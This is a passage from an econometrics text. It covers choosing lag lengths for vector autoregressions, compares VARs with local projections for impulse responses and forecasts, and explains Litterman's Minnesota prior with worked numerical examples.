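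In a VAR, errors also spread from one series to another. Estima describes a company that forecasts its sales using GDP. The forecast of sales two quarters ahead depends on the forecast of GDP one quarter ahead, so a poor GDP forecast will probably lead to a poor sales forecast. The company could add series that help predict GDP, but then it would need good forecasts of those series as well, and there would always be more series worth adding.

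Least squares also tends to underestimate persistence in short samples. In Lütkepohl's simulation with 30 observations, each of the two series had a coefficient of 0.5 on its own first lag, but the estimates averaged 0.41 and 0.44. This happens partly because the forecaster has to estimate the mean from the same sample. If a series stays high for most of the sample, the estimated mean is too high, and the long departure from the true mean looks like short movements around the estimated one.

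For a single series with one lag and a constant, the bias is approximately −(1 + 3a_1)/T. With a_1 = 0.8 and 30 observations, the estimate averages about 0.69. A forecaster using that value would expect 22 per cent of today's gap from the mean to remain after four quarters, but the true figure is 41 per cent. With 120 observations, the bias shrinks to about −0.03.

### When a model is too small

Leaving out lags or series that matter also makes forecasts worse. The average squared forecast error is the sum of the innovation variance, the variance caused by estimation, and the squared bias from whatever the model leaves out or gets systematically wrong.

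If a predictor has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, leaving it out adds β² to the average squared error, where β is its true coefficient. Estimating the coefficient instead adds about σ²/T, where σ² is the error variance and T is the number of observations. Including the predictor therefore lowers the average squared error only if β is larger in absolute value than σ/√T, which is about one standard error of the estimate. With σ = 1 and T = 120, this threshold is 0.09.

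A larger sample reduces the forecast error that comes from estimating coefficients, but not the error that comes from leaving out relevant terms. In the running example, a one-lag autoregression for growth has an error variance of 1.09 instead of 1 even with an infinitely long sample. The best model size therefore depends on the amount of data.

The true process may also have infinitely many lags, in which case no finite number is exactly right. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) warns that unnecessary lags make forecasts less precise, but adds that a rule that keeps more lags may then forecast better in samples of moderate size.

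Choosing the number of lags involves a similar trade-off for impulse responses. A VAR with too few lags can produce narrow confidence intervals that miss the true response too often. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic*, found that VAR intervals become robust only when the model includes so many lags that the intervals are as wide as those from local projections, which estimate the response at each horizon with a separate regression.

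### Litterman's simulation

Litterman used a simulation to compare leaving predictors out with shrinking their coefficients. A variable Y depended on six mutually independent predictors, each with a variance of 1. He drew their coefficients from normal distributions centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first predictor, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. This setup represents an analyst who knows which predictors are likely to matter most, but not what their effects are.

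He generated 3,000 artificial data sets for each combination of sample size and noise level. On each data set he ran least squares with the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all six. He also used a stepwise procedure, which kept the smallest number of predictors for which a 5 per cent test did not reject leaving out the rest. The Bayesian estimate used all six but combined the data with the distributions from which he had drawn the coefficients. Combining them pulls each estimate towards zero, most strongly for the later predictors and when the data are least informative.

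The table gives the sum of the squared errors in the six coefficients, averaged over the data sets. If a model leaves out a predictor, the estimate of that coefficient counts as zero. Because the predictors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the numbers also measure how much each method adds to the variance of the forecast error. The population R² is the share of Y's variance that the six predictors would explain if the analyst knew their coefficients.

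| Method | R² 0.27, 13 observations | R² 0.27, 31 observations | R² 0.60, 13 observations | R² 0.97, 13 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, first predictor | 0.902 | 0.656 | 0.629 | 0.546 |
| Least squares, first two | 1.092 | 0.555 | 0.483 | 0.296 |
| Least squares, all six | 4.227 | 1.023 | 1.059 | 0.042 |
| Least squares, stepwise choice | 1.873 | 0.693 | 0.657 | 0.055 |
| Bayesian, all six | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.034 |
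| Bayesian, wrong prior | 0.809 | 0.518 | 0.421 | 0.047 |

With 13 observations and an R² of 0.27, the best least-squares forecast uses only the first of the six predictors. Its error is 0.902, of which about 0.49 comes from omitting the other five and the rest from estimation. Using all six removes the omission error but raises the estimation error to 4.227. Because the noise in Y has a variance of 4, estimating six coefficients more than doubles the variance of the forecast error. The exact formula for independent regressors implies an estimation error of 4.0, while the simple formula gives only 1.85.

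The best number of predictors increases with more data or less noise. At the same R² but with 31 observations, least squares forecasts best with two predictors. With an R² of 0.97, using all six gives better forecasts than any other least-squares choice at each of the three sample sizes Litterman tried (13, 19 and 31). The stepwise procedure improves little on a sensible fixed choice, and with the noisiest data it does much worse than using the first predictor alone.

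The Bayesian estimate is more accurate than any of the least-squares estimates in every column. It doesn't have to treat a coefficient as either completely unknown or exactly zero, so it can use weak predictors without giving them too much influence.

Litterman acknowledged that this comparison gave the Bayesian method an unrealistic advantage, because its prior exactly matched the distribution of the true coefficients. He repeated the estimation with prior variances four times too large. The Bayesian method still clearly beat least squares in the noisier cases, but it did slightly worse than least squares with all six predictors when the R² was 0.97.

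The wrong prior was still centred on zero and ranked the predictors correctly, and its only error was that it was too loose. A prior that is too tight, or that ranks the predictors badly, could shrink a coefficient that ought to be large. The simulated predictors were also uncorrelated, unlike the lags in a VAR.

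## Choosing the number of lags for forecasts and for impulse responses

Because even a useless lag improves the fit, forecasters need a rule that makes each lag pay for its coefficients. Most use an information criterion, which adds a penalty for the n²p lag coefficients to a measure of how badly the VAR fits. They compute it for every p up to some maximum and choose the p with the lowest total. Ivanov and Kilian (2001), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, give the three common versions:

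Akaike: AIC(p) = ln|Σ̂(p)| + (2/T) n²p

Hannan-Quinn: HQC(p) = ln|Σ̂(p)| + (2 ln ln T / T) n²p

Schwarz: SIC(p) = ln|Σ̂(p)| + (ln T / T) n²p

Here Σ̂(p) is the covariance matrix of the residuals from a VAR with p lags, and the vertical bars denote its determinant. With one series, the determinant is the residual variance. With several uncorrelated series, it is the product of their residual variances, so it falls when any equation fits better. The T observations must be the same for every p. If the maximum is eight lags, even the one-lag VAR must leave out the first eight observations.

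With seven series, each additional lag adds 49 coefficients. For 120 observations, the table shows how far an additional lag must lower the log determinant to be worth including, and the improvement needed in each equation if it is spread evenly over all seven.

| Criterion | Required fall in the log determinant | Equivalent fall in each residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| Akaike | 0.82 | 11 per cent |
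| Hannan-Quinn | 1.28 | 17 per cent |
| Schwarz | 1.95 | 24 per cent |

The 2 in Akaike's penalty comes from the difference between how well a model fits its sample and how well it forecasts. With k coefficients in an equation, the log of the forecast error variance exceeds the log of the mean squared residual by about 2k/T. Adding that difference for every equation turns the log determinant of the residual covariance matrix into an estimate of the same quantity for the one-step forecast errors. The final prediction error, which Stata reports next to the three criteria, makes the same correction without taking logs.

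Schwarz's penalty comes from approximating the probability of each lag length given the data. It is heavier than Akaike's in samples of eight or more observations, and the Hannan-Quinn penalty is heavier than Akaike's in samples of 16 or more.

### Finding the true lag length or forecasting well

If the true process has a finite number of lags, the Schwarz and Hannan-Quinn criteria are consistent, meaning that the probability of selecting that number approaches 1 as the sample grows. Akaike's criterion is not consistent, and for a single series the chance that it selects one useless extra lag over the correct number stays at about 16 per cent however long the sample. With the Schwarz criterion, that chance is about 3 per cent at 120 observations and keeps falling as the sample grows.

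Consistency matters less if the true process has infinitely many lags, because then there is no correct number to choose. Akaike's criterion is better in that case. The number of lags it chooses grows with the sample, and in large samples its forecasts are about as accurate as those from the best finite number of lags. Schwarz's criterion tends to choose too few. However, both results are for large samples, and a macroeconomic VAR can have almost as many coefficients per equation as observations.

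### Tests, residual checks and seasonal lags

Some economists test the lags one at a time instead. They start with the maximum number of lags and test whether all n² coefficients on the longest lag are zero. If they cannot reject this, they drop that lag and test the next longest, stopping at the first rejection. The likelihood-ratio statistic is T times the fall in the log determinant from adding the lag, and they compare it with a chi-squared distribution with n² degrees of freedom.

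In a large system this test is lenient. With seven series and 120 observations, a lag passes at the 5 per cent level if it lowers the log determinant by 0.55, whereas Akaike's criterion requires 0.82. A useless sixth lag would lower it by roughly 0.64 on average, because the equations already contain so many coefficients, so the test would usually keep the lag. Repeating the test makes this worse, because even if each test had the right error rate, seven independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one false rejection.

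With the portmanteau test, the economist instead starts with one lag and checks whether the residuals are correlated with their own past or with one another's. If they are, the equations have missed something predictable, so the economist adds a lag and repeats the check. The residuals are worth examining whichever rule sets p, because a strong correlation at a particular lag shows where the model fails. But an insignificant result is weak evidence that p is large enough, because the test combines so many correlations that it can easily miss a small one.

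Seasonal data often need a lag of a full year. Retail sales this December resemble those of last December, so a monthly VAR on unadjusted data may need lag 12 even if lags 3 to 11 add nothing. A procedure that adds one lag at a time can stop long before lag 12. Forecasters can include only lags 1, 2 and 12, which for three series means 27 lag coefficients instead of 108. If the seasonal pattern is stable, they can use a separate constant for each month, or adjust the data first. It is also common to fix the length at four lags for quarterly data and 12 for monthly data, which covers a full year.

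### Validation on rolling forecast origins

Information criteria indirectly measure one-step accuracy for all the series together. A forecaster who cares about inflation a year ahead can measure the accuracy of that forecast directly by running the out-of-sample test from the first section for each candidate p. The forecaster moves the forecast origin (the date at which each forecast is made) forward one quarter at a time and chooses the p with the lowest RMSFE for inflation four quarters ahead.

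Comparing lag lengths by their out-of-sample forecast errors accounts for the estimation error that each lag adds, and does not require assuming that the model is correct. But the comparison is noisy. The forecast periods overlap, so a difference of 1 or 2 per cent between four lags and five could easily be luck. A sensible forecaster compares a few quite different lengths and chooses the shorter one when the results are close.

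### Which criterion serves impulse responses

Lag length also affects impulse responses, and forecast tests don't measure how accurate those are. Ivanov and Kilian therefore ran a simulation in which they knew the true responses. They took data from eight published VAR studies, four quarterly and four monthly, with between two and seven series. They fitted VARs with several lag lengths to each data set (2, 4 and 6 for quarterly data, and 4, 6, 8 and 10 for monthly) and treated each fitted VAR as a true model. Three further studies supplied models that impose shared long-run relations. Using five sample sizes for each model gave 180 cases.

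For each case they generated 5,000 artificial samples. They used each rule to choose the number of lags, up to eight for quarterly data and 12 for monthly, and computed the impulse responses with the original study's identifying assumptions. The table gives the mean squared error of the responses over four years, divided by the error from using the true number of lags.

| Data and sample size | Akaike | Hannan-Quinn | Schwarz | Likelihood-ratio tests, 5 per cent |
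|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 240 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Monthly, 600 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.12 |
| Quarterly, 80 | 1.76 | 1.18 | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| Quarterly, 120 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.84 |
| Quarterly, 200 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 1.59 |

Ivanov and Kilian recommend Akaike's criterion for monthly VARs, Schwarz's for quarterly VARs with up to 120 observations, and Hannan-Quinn for longer quarterly samples. They advise against sequential tests altogether. The version published in 2005, *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection For VAR Impulse Response Analysis*, reaches the same conclusions about the three criteria.

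With 80 quarters of data, choosing the lag length by the Schwarz criterion gives results 21 per cent better than using the true lag length. The criterion usually selects too few lags, but the bias from omitting lags adds less error than estimating them would. In larger samples the estimation error shrinks but the bias does not, so selecting too few lags becomes a disadvantage.

Akaike's criterion has the opposite problem in small samples. With seven series, 80 quarters and a true length of four lags, going from four lags to eight lowers the log determinant by roughly 6.4 on average, although the extra lags are useless. Akaike's penalty rises by only 4.9, so the criterion tends to select the longest VAR considered. The Hannan-Quinn penalty rises by 7.2 and Schwarz's by 10.7.

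The difference between the criteria depends on the horizon, which these averages don't show. For monthly data, the Schwarz criterion's error is up to 1.7 times Akaike's in the first two years, and in small samples the two are close at longer horizons. Every true process in the simulation had between two and ten lags, and Ivanov and Kilian warn that their ranking may not hold for a process with infinitely many lags, or for forecasting.

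Their measure also ignores the uncertainty bands. Kilian's *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order* (2001) found that using too few lags damages impulse responses much more than using too many. A VAR with too few lags can understate the true dynamics and give misleadingly narrow bands.

### Where forecasts and responses part ways

Omitted lags can be harmless for forecasts and still distort the responses. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Local Projections or VARs?*, use a simple process that shows this clearly:

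y_t = 0.85 y_(t-1) + ε_t + 0.1 ε_(t-1)

The last term is small, but because of it no finite number of lags is exactly right. Suppose that a forecaster fits a single lag to a very long sample. The estimated coefficient settles at 0.874, since it absorbs part of the missing term, and iterating it gives the responses in the third column:

| Periods ahead | True response | Response from one lag | Increase in forecast error variance |
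|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.874 | 0.8 per cent |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.763 | 0.4 per cent |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.582 | 0.4 per cent |
| 8 | 0.305 | 0.339 | 0.4 per cent |
| 12 | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.3 per cent |

The loss in forecast accuracy is too small to notice, but the impulse response is 8 per cent too small after one period and 24 per cent too large after twelve. The loss is small because most of the error at long horizons comes from future disturbances, which are the same whatever the model. An impulse response excludes these disturbances, so they don't mask the model's error.

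The distant responses are wrong because the VAR fits only the correlations between values up to p periods apart. It extrapolates everything further out by multiplying the same coefficients together, and this extrapolation drifts away from the true values if the fitted correlations do not determine the rest exactly. In a stable VAR, the extrapolated responses must also eventually decay exponentially, whether or not the true ones do.

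### Local projections

In 2005 the economist Òscar Jordà proposed estimating each response directly instead. A local projection takes the outcome h periods later and regresses it on what is known today:

y_(t+h) = μ_h + β_h x_t + γ_h′ r_t + (p lags of all the series) + e_(t+h)

To trace the effect of the interest rate on growth, the economist proceeds as follows:

1. Take growth h quarters ahead as the outcome y and today's interest rate as x.
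2. Put into r the current values of any series that the rate may respond to within the quarter. Including current growth there gives the same identification as ordering growth first in a VAR.
3. Add p lags of growth, the rate and any other series.
4. Estimate the regression by ordinary least squares. The coefficient β_h is the response of growth after h quarters.
5. Move the outcome one quarter further ahead and run a new regression.

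In the running example, a very long sample would give β_1 = −0.2, β_2 = −0.22 and β_3 = −0.17, the same responses as the VAR with growth ordered first. The controls isolate the shock. Least squares would give the same β_h if the economist first regressed today's rate on all the controls and then used only the part they don't explain.

The error e_(t+h) contains every disturbance between t + 1 and t + h, so the errors of neighbouring observations overlap. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* recommends standard errors that allow for this, such as those of Newey and West. If the controls include lags, standard errors that allow only for changing variance are usually enough, and Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend either these or a bootstrap. Each extra horizon also removes one observation from the end of the sample. With 80 quarters, four lags and a horizon of 20, 56 observations remain.

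Local projections often look jagged because they estimate each horizon separately. In their 2025 primer, Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing p by fitting an auxiliary VAR to the same series and taking the lag length that minimizes Akaike's criterion. *Inference for High-Dimensional Local Projection* (2026) similarly advises choosing the lags at a horizon of one or two periods when the number of series is large.

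### Why the two methods agree with unlimited lags

Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and Christian Wolf proved in 2021 that local projections and VARs estimate the same impulse responses when data and lags are unlimited. Many economists had thought of the two methods as different ways to identify shocks. The responses on impact are always the same because both methods isolate the shock in the same way. At later horizons, a VAR with enough lags reproduces every correlation in the data, so iterating it gives the same number as regressing directly on the shock. This holds for any identifying assumption, including restrictions on signs or long-run effects.

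With p lags, VAR and local projection estimates of an impulse response agree closely up to about horizon p but can differ beyond it. The primer re-estimated four well-known applications on monetary policy, taxes, government purchases and technology. More than a year after the shock, the VAR's standard error was typically around 0.4 times that of the local projection, and the two estimates often differed by more than the VAR's standard error. We cannot tell from real data which estimate was closer to the truth.

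### Six thousand artificial economies

Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021), in *Local Projections vs. VARs*, compared the methods in a simulation designed to resemble US macroeconomic data. They drew 6,000 random sets of five series from a model of 207 quarterly series driven by six common factors. Half the sets contained the federal funds rate, for studying monetary shocks, and half contained federal government spending. No set exactly follows a VAR with a finite number of lags. In the median set, lags beyond the fourth account for 23 per cent of the total size of the true lag coefficients.

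For each set they generated 5,000 samples of 200 quarters and estimated the responses with four lags. Up to horizon four, the two methods performed almost identically. After that, the local projections were nearly unbiased, but their variance stayed high. The VARs had a noticeable bias at intermediate horizons, and their variance fell quickly towards zero.

Whether the bias is worth accepting depends on how much it matters to the user. Li and colleagues measured the loss from each estimate as

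ω × bias² + (1 − ω) × variance

With ω = 0.5, this ranks the methods by mean squared error, and the VAR did better than local projections at almost every horizon. An economist usually has to give squared bias at least four times the weight of variance to prefer local projections. Shrinkage methods did better than both for most users. Unless bias mattered a great deal, smoothed local projections were best at short horizons and Bayesian VARs at longer ones.

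The results changed little with eight lags, and halving the sample to 100 quarters strengthened the case for shrinkage. In more persistent data, the Bayesian VAR became sensitive to its prior at long horizons. Li and colleagues also asked whether the data could show when to switch methods. Standard tests and criteria seldom detected the four-lag VAR's errors, even when they were large, and Akaike's criterion almost always selected very few lags.

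### How often the intervals miss

A biased estimate with a small variance can have a low mean squared error. It also has a narrow confidence interval in the wrong place. In *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic*, published in *Econometrica* in July 2026, Montiel Olea and colleagues show how serious this can be. The preprint of 2024 gives the model as

y_t = A y_(t-1) + H [ε_t + T^(−ζ) (α_1 ε_(t-1) + α_2 ε_(t-2) + ...)]

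This is a VAR plus a small remainder made of past shocks. Omitted lags, omitted series and measurement error produce such a remainder, as do most theoretical models of the economy. The remainder shrinks as the sample grows, at a speed set by ζ, so that it stays comparable to the sampling error.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the usual local projection interval contains the true response as often as it should whenever ζ is above 1/4. The VAR interval generally requires ζ above 1/2, and so a much smaller remainder. Between the two values, a test will almost surely detect the remainder in a large sample. The local projection interval still works there, but the VAR interval's chance of containing the true response generally falls to zero.

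Local projections are less sensitive to omitted lags with small effects because they are doubly robust. Omitting a lag biases β_h only if the lag affects the outcome and is correlated with the estimated shock, and the bias is proportional to the product of these two links. If each link has a size of 0.1, the product is 0.01, which is negligible compared with a standard error of about 0.1. In a VAR, the bias is proportional to the effect of the omitted lags, so it would be on the order of 0.1, as large as the standard error. A local projection must still control for the lags that predict strongly, or the two links will not both be small.

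For ζ = 1/2, the largest possible bias of the VAR, measured in its own standard errors, is

M × √(V_LP / V_VAR − 1)

where V_LP and V_VAR are the variances of the two estimates and M²/T is roughly the share of the error variance that comes from the remainder. Neither the number of series nor the horizon matters except through these quantities. The table works out the case M = 1. With 100 observations, the remainder then accounts for just 1 per cent of the error variance.

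| VAR standard error relative to local projection | Largest bias, in VAR standard errors | Lowest coverage of a 90 per cent VAR interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.87 | 1 per cent |
| 0.4 | 2.29 | 26 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 47 per cent |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 77 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 86 per cent |
| 1 | 0 | 90 per cent |

At the ratio of 0.4 typical of the longer horizons in published applications, a nominal 90 per cent interval could contain the true value only a quarter of the time. A test that compares the VAR with the local projection would detect this misspecification only 26 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent level, and 17 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level. Failing to find significant misspecification is therefore weak evidence that the VAR is correctly specified.

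These are worst cases, but the remainder that does the most damage has an ordinary shape, either a single hump or one swing up and down, much like the effects of slow adjustment or overshooting. Montiel Olea and colleagues also simulated 5,000 samples of 240 quarters from the Smets-Wouters model, a standard theoretical model of the US economy, and estimated how inflation responds to a wage cost shock. Akaike's criterion typically selected two lags. The VAR intervals then missed the true response much too often at all but the shortest horizons, whereas the local projection intervals had close to the right coverage.

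With four or eight lags, the VAR intervals were reliable up to about that many quarters ahead, but they were as wide as the local projection intervals. Beyond that horizon they were unreliable again. Adding lags reduced the remainder only slowly. M was 3.2 with four lags, 1.9 with eight and still 0.9 with 20.

The theorem shows that only VAR intervals this wide are safe against every such remainder. Widening the interval to allow for the largest bias doesn't help much, since for M above 2 the result is wider than the local projection interval. The practical advice is to compare the VAR and local projection intervals and, if the VAR's are much narrower, to add lags until they are not.

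Extra lags can also make local projections more robust. *Intentionally Overidentifying Local Projections* (2026) combines extra lags with a different estimator and obtains valid intervals under remainders that shrink even more slowly. A popular repair for VARs fits one more lag than necessary and ignores the extra coefficient when computing the responses. The paper also shows that this repair fails in a simple misspecified model.

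### When a VAR is still the better choice

Even so, Li and colleagues found that VARs usually have smaller typical errors than local projections in ordinary samples. A VAR is therefore usually the better choice for someone who needs one number, such as the most likely effect of a rate rise on output in three years. The primer also says that VARs with few lags are generally preferable by mean squared error, but it recommends local projections because researchers also have to report the uncertainty in their published estimates honestly.

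The VAR is more accurate on average, but if M is above 1, some remainder will give it a larger mean squared error than the local projection. An economist who wants protection against the worst case can average the two estimates, giving the local projection a weight of M²/(1 + M²), which is 50 per cent for M = 1 and 80 per cent for M = 2. M is unknown in practice, so the economist has to choose the weight by judging how far to trust the VAR.

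### Direct and iterated forecasts

Forecasters face the same trade-off when they look several periods ahead. An iterated forecast feeds each prediction back into the VAR. A direct forecast comes from a separate regression of the value h periods ahead on today's values, so it is the forecasting counterpart of a local projection. The direct method avoids extrapolation, but its coefficients are less precise.

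The effect of that imprecision can be calculated for one series with a known mean and a coefficient of 0.8. Four quarters ahead, estimation error adds 4.2σ²/T to the variance of the iterated forecast and 6.8σ²/T to that of the direct forecast. Eight quarters ahead, it adds 2.8σ²/T and 11.0σ²/T, respectively. Estimation error adds less to the iterated forecast because its formula makes the effect of today's value fade, whereas the direct regression has to estimate that fading from the data.

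In return, the direct forecast removes the bias caused by omitted lags, but this bias is usually small for forecasts. In the process with the coefficient of 0.85 and the small extra term, a direct one-lag forecast would reduce the error variance eight quarters ahead by only 0.4 per cent in an unlimited sample. That gain would outweigh the extra estimation error only after roughly 700 observations, or 175 years of quarterly data.

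Results on real data are similar. In 2006, Massimiliano Marcellino, James Stock and Mark Watson compared iterated and direct forecasts on about 170 monthly US series, using models with one or two series. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, especially when the models could include many lags, and their advantage grew with the horizon. Iterating is therefore the sensible default for forecasts. A direct regression is worth trying when a VAR's errors at the horizon being forecast are much larger than its one-step errors imply, and the rolling-origin test can show which method forecasts better.

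## Shrinking coefficients towards a random walk: the Minnesota prior

A VAR with six lags gives lag 6 a freely estimated coefficient and lag 7 a coefficient of exactly zero. Litterman objected that forecasters' beliefs don't change so abruptly from one lag to the next. They cut off distant lags because they expect recent values to matter more, and he thought that expectation should be built directly into the model. He proposed including as many lags as the computer could handle and shrinking their coefficients towards zero, more strongly for more distant lags.

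He objected to leaving out series for the same reason. Data Resources, Inc. (DRI), a commercial forecasting firm, based its investment equations on a theory in which firms invest according to the output they expect. Anything that helps to predict output should then affect investment, but DRI's equation used only past output to represent expected output. Like least squares in his simulation, it treated every effect as either completely unknown or exactly zero.

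### Information with a stated strength

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the forecaster knows about a coefficient before seeing the data. If the distribution is normal, its mean m is the best guess. Its standard deviation v measures how far the true value may lie from that guess, so a small v makes the prior strong.

Suppose that the data give an estimate b with standard error s. For a single coefficient, the combined estimate is

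w b + (1 − w) m, where w = v² / (v² + s²)

The weight on the data, w, is one half when the prior and the data are equally precise. It rises towards 1 as the sample grows and s shrinks, so a mistaken prior does less harm.

### Litterman's specification

As the best guess for every series, Litterman chose a random walk with an unknown constant. The coefficient on a series' own first lag therefore has a prior mean of 1, and all the other lag coefficients have prior means of 0. Their standard deviations follow two formulas:

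own lag l: λ / l

lag l of series j in the equation for series i: θ λ σ_i / (l σ_j)

The overall tightness, λ, is the prior standard deviation of the coefficient on a series' own first lag, so a smaller λ means stronger shrinkage. Dividing by the lag l tightens the prior for distant lags. The factor θ, normally below 1, tightens it for lags of other series, because a series' own past usually predicts it best. The constant has a flat prior, so the data alone determine it. With seven series and six lags, λ, θ and seven estimated σs set the prior standard deviations of all 294 lag coefficients.

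The ratio σ_i/σ_j makes the prior independent of the units. Suppose an interest rate equation includes GNP, and the forecaster switches from measuring GNP in billions of dollars to trillions. The coefficient on GNP becomes a thousand times larger, so a fixed prior standard deviation of 0.04 would be a thousand times stricter in economic terms. With the ratio, σ_j falls to a thousandth of its old value, so the prior standard deviation also becomes a thousand times larger.

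For σ_i, Litterman used the standard error of a univariate autoregression with six lags, which measures the typical size of the surprises, or forecast errors, in the series. He suspected that the size of one series' response to another depends on the relative size of their surprises. Ridge regression normally uses each variable's overall standard deviation, but a price level that rises steadily for 30 years has a large standard deviation even if it is easy to predict.

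A random walk is a poor guess for some series, and for GNP growth he suggested a prior mean below 1 on the own first lag. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) sets this prior mean to 1 for persistent series and 0 for those that return quickly to their average. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) uses 0 for one of its three series and 0.6 for the other two.

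### What the prior does to an estimate

With λ = θ = 0.2 and equal σs, the coefficient on a variable's own first lag has a prior mean of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.2. If least squares gives 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10, and each coefficient is treated separately, the weight on the data is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8 and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76.

The first lag of another series has a prior standard deviation of only 0.04. An estimate of 0.30 with the same standard error gets a weight of 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.01) = 0.14 and shrinks to 0.04. With more distant lags the shrinkage becomes severe:

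| Lag | Prior standard deviation, own lag | Weight on the data | Prior standard deviation, other series | Weight on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 80 per cent | 0.040 | 14 per cent |
| 2 | 0.100 | 50 per cent | 0.020 | 4 per cent |
| 4 | 0.050 | 20 per cent | 0.010 | 1 per cent |
| 6 | 0.033 | 10 per cent | 0.007 | 0.4 per cent |

These settings give strong feedback almost no prior probability, since a cross-lag coefficient of 0.30 would lie 7.5 prior standard deviations from zero. In the running example, the true growth equation has weights of 0.5 on lagged growth and −0.2 on the lagged interest rate. With 120 quarters of data that match the true process exactly, estimating the two coefficients together under this prior gives about 0.52 and −0.06, which removes almost three quarters of the interest rate's effect.

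The resulting bias raises the variance of the one-quarter growth forecast error by about 5 per cent. Least squares would have added only 2.5 per cent, because the equation has three coefficients to estimate. Litterman's settings suit systems with dozens of coefficients per equation, most of them small. A forecaster should loosen these settings in a small system with strong feedback, and an economist who wants to measure the feedback has even more reason to.

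### Ridge regression and artificial observations

When an equation has many coefficients, the combined estimate minimizes the sum of the squared residuals plus a penalty:

σ_i² × [sum over all lag coefficients of (b_k − m_k)² / v_k²]

This is ridge regression with two changes. Ordinary ridge regression pulls every coefficient towards zero with the same force, whereas here the own first lag has a target of 1 and each coefficient has its own penalty. If X has one row per quarter and one column per regressor, the solution is

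b = (X′X + k R′R)^(−1) (X′y + k R′r), where k = σ_i²/λ²

R is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 0 for the constant, l for own lag l, and lσ_j/(θσ_i) for lag l of another series j. The vector r has a 1 for the own first lag and zeros elsewhere.

The forecaster can get the same answer by adding invented rows to the data and running ordinary least squares. For a series' own first lag, the row has 5σ_i in that lag's column, zeros in all the others, and an outcome of 5σ_i, where 5 is 1/λ. If the coefficient is b, the squared residual of this row is 25σ_i²(1 − b)², which equals the penalty.

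In the example with an own-lag estimate of 0.70, a standard error of 0.10 means the real data contribute a sum of squares of 100σ_i². The invented row adds 25σ_i² at a coefficient value of 1, so the combined estimate is (100 × 0.70 + 25 × 1)/125 = 0.76, as before. The row for another series' first lag has 25σ_j in that lag's column and an outcome of zero. It adds 625σ_i² to the penalty for each squared unit of the coefficient, so it pulls the coefficient towards zero much more strongly.

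Econometricians call these rows dummy observations. With seven series and six lags, each equation has 42 of them. They make the estimate unique even when an equation has more coefficients than real observations.

### The conjugate version

Litterman treated the variance of each equation's error as known and estimated the equations separately. Separate estimation loses no precision in an unrestricted VAR, but it loses some here because the invented rows differ between equations. They differ because a lag that is a series' own in one equation belongs to another series in the next. Joint estimation would have required inverting a matrix with 301 rows and columns, which Litterman considered too much computing at the time.

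The natural conjugate prior solves both problems. It gives Σ an inverse-Wishart prior and makes the prior variances of the coefficients in each equation proportional to that equation's error variance. "Conjugate" means that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, so we can compute it with formulas instead of simulation. Every equation uses the same invented rows, and the largest matrix to invert is 43 by 43.

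However, if all the equations share the same rows, the prior cannot be tighter for other series' lags than for own lags, so θ must equal 1. At λ = 0.2, the cross-lag estimate of 0.30 would then shrink only to 0.24 instead of 0.04. The forecaster can lower λ to compensate, but this also pulls the own lags harder towards the random walk.

Stata's *bayes* command for VARs uses the conjugate version by default and offers the original prior, with its fixed covariance matrix, as an option. The thesis *Bayesian analysis of vector autoregressions* compared Litterman's prior with more general ones. All the Bayesian methods forecast better than least squares except where the data were informative enough to dominate the prior. The more general priors usually did better than Litterman's.

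### Priors on sums and on starting values

The Minnesota prior treats the coefficients as independent, but long-range forecasts depend heavily on their sum. With six own lags and λ = 0.2, the prior for the sum has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so half of its probability lies above 1. For a series that depends only on its own past, a sum above 1 makes the forecasts explode.

Doan, Litterman and Sims (1984), in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, therefore added a prior on the sum. It consists of one more invented row for each series. In the row for inflation, current inflation and all its lags equal its average over the first few quarters of the sample, divided by a tightness setting μ. Everything else in the row is zero, including the constant. The residual in the inflation equation is then

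(1 − sum of the coefficients on inflation's own lags) × initial average / μ

so a small μ pushes the sum towards 1. In the other equations, the same row pushes the coefficients on lagged inflation to sum to zero. Pushed to the limit, this turns the system into a VAR in changes and rules out any tendency for two series to stay close together in the long run.

The initial-observation prior, which Sims proposed later, avoids this. It uses a single row in which every series and all its lags equal their initial averages and the constant's entry is one, with the whole row again divided by a tightness setting. It favours models that forecast no change when all the series are at their initial averages. The series in such a model can be random walks, have fixed means equal to those averages, or share long-run movements.

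Both additions limit the effect of a flat prior on the constant. In a persistent system, small changes in the constant and the lag coefficients can make much of the sample look like a predictable return from unusual starting values. The model then fits history well, but its forecasts continue the spurious return. Litterman thought complete ignorance about the constant was one of the prior's most objectionable features. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* uses another remedy, rewriting the VAR in terms of the series' long-run means so that the forecaster can put a prior directly on, say, average inflation.

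### How tight the prior should be

Litterman tried several values of λ and compared the forecast errors. The usual method today is to choose the value with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data after averaging over all the coefficients that the prior allows. It can be written as a product,

p(Y | λ) = p(y_1 | λ) × p(y_2 | y_1, λ) × ... × p(y_T | y_1, ..., y_(T-1), λ)

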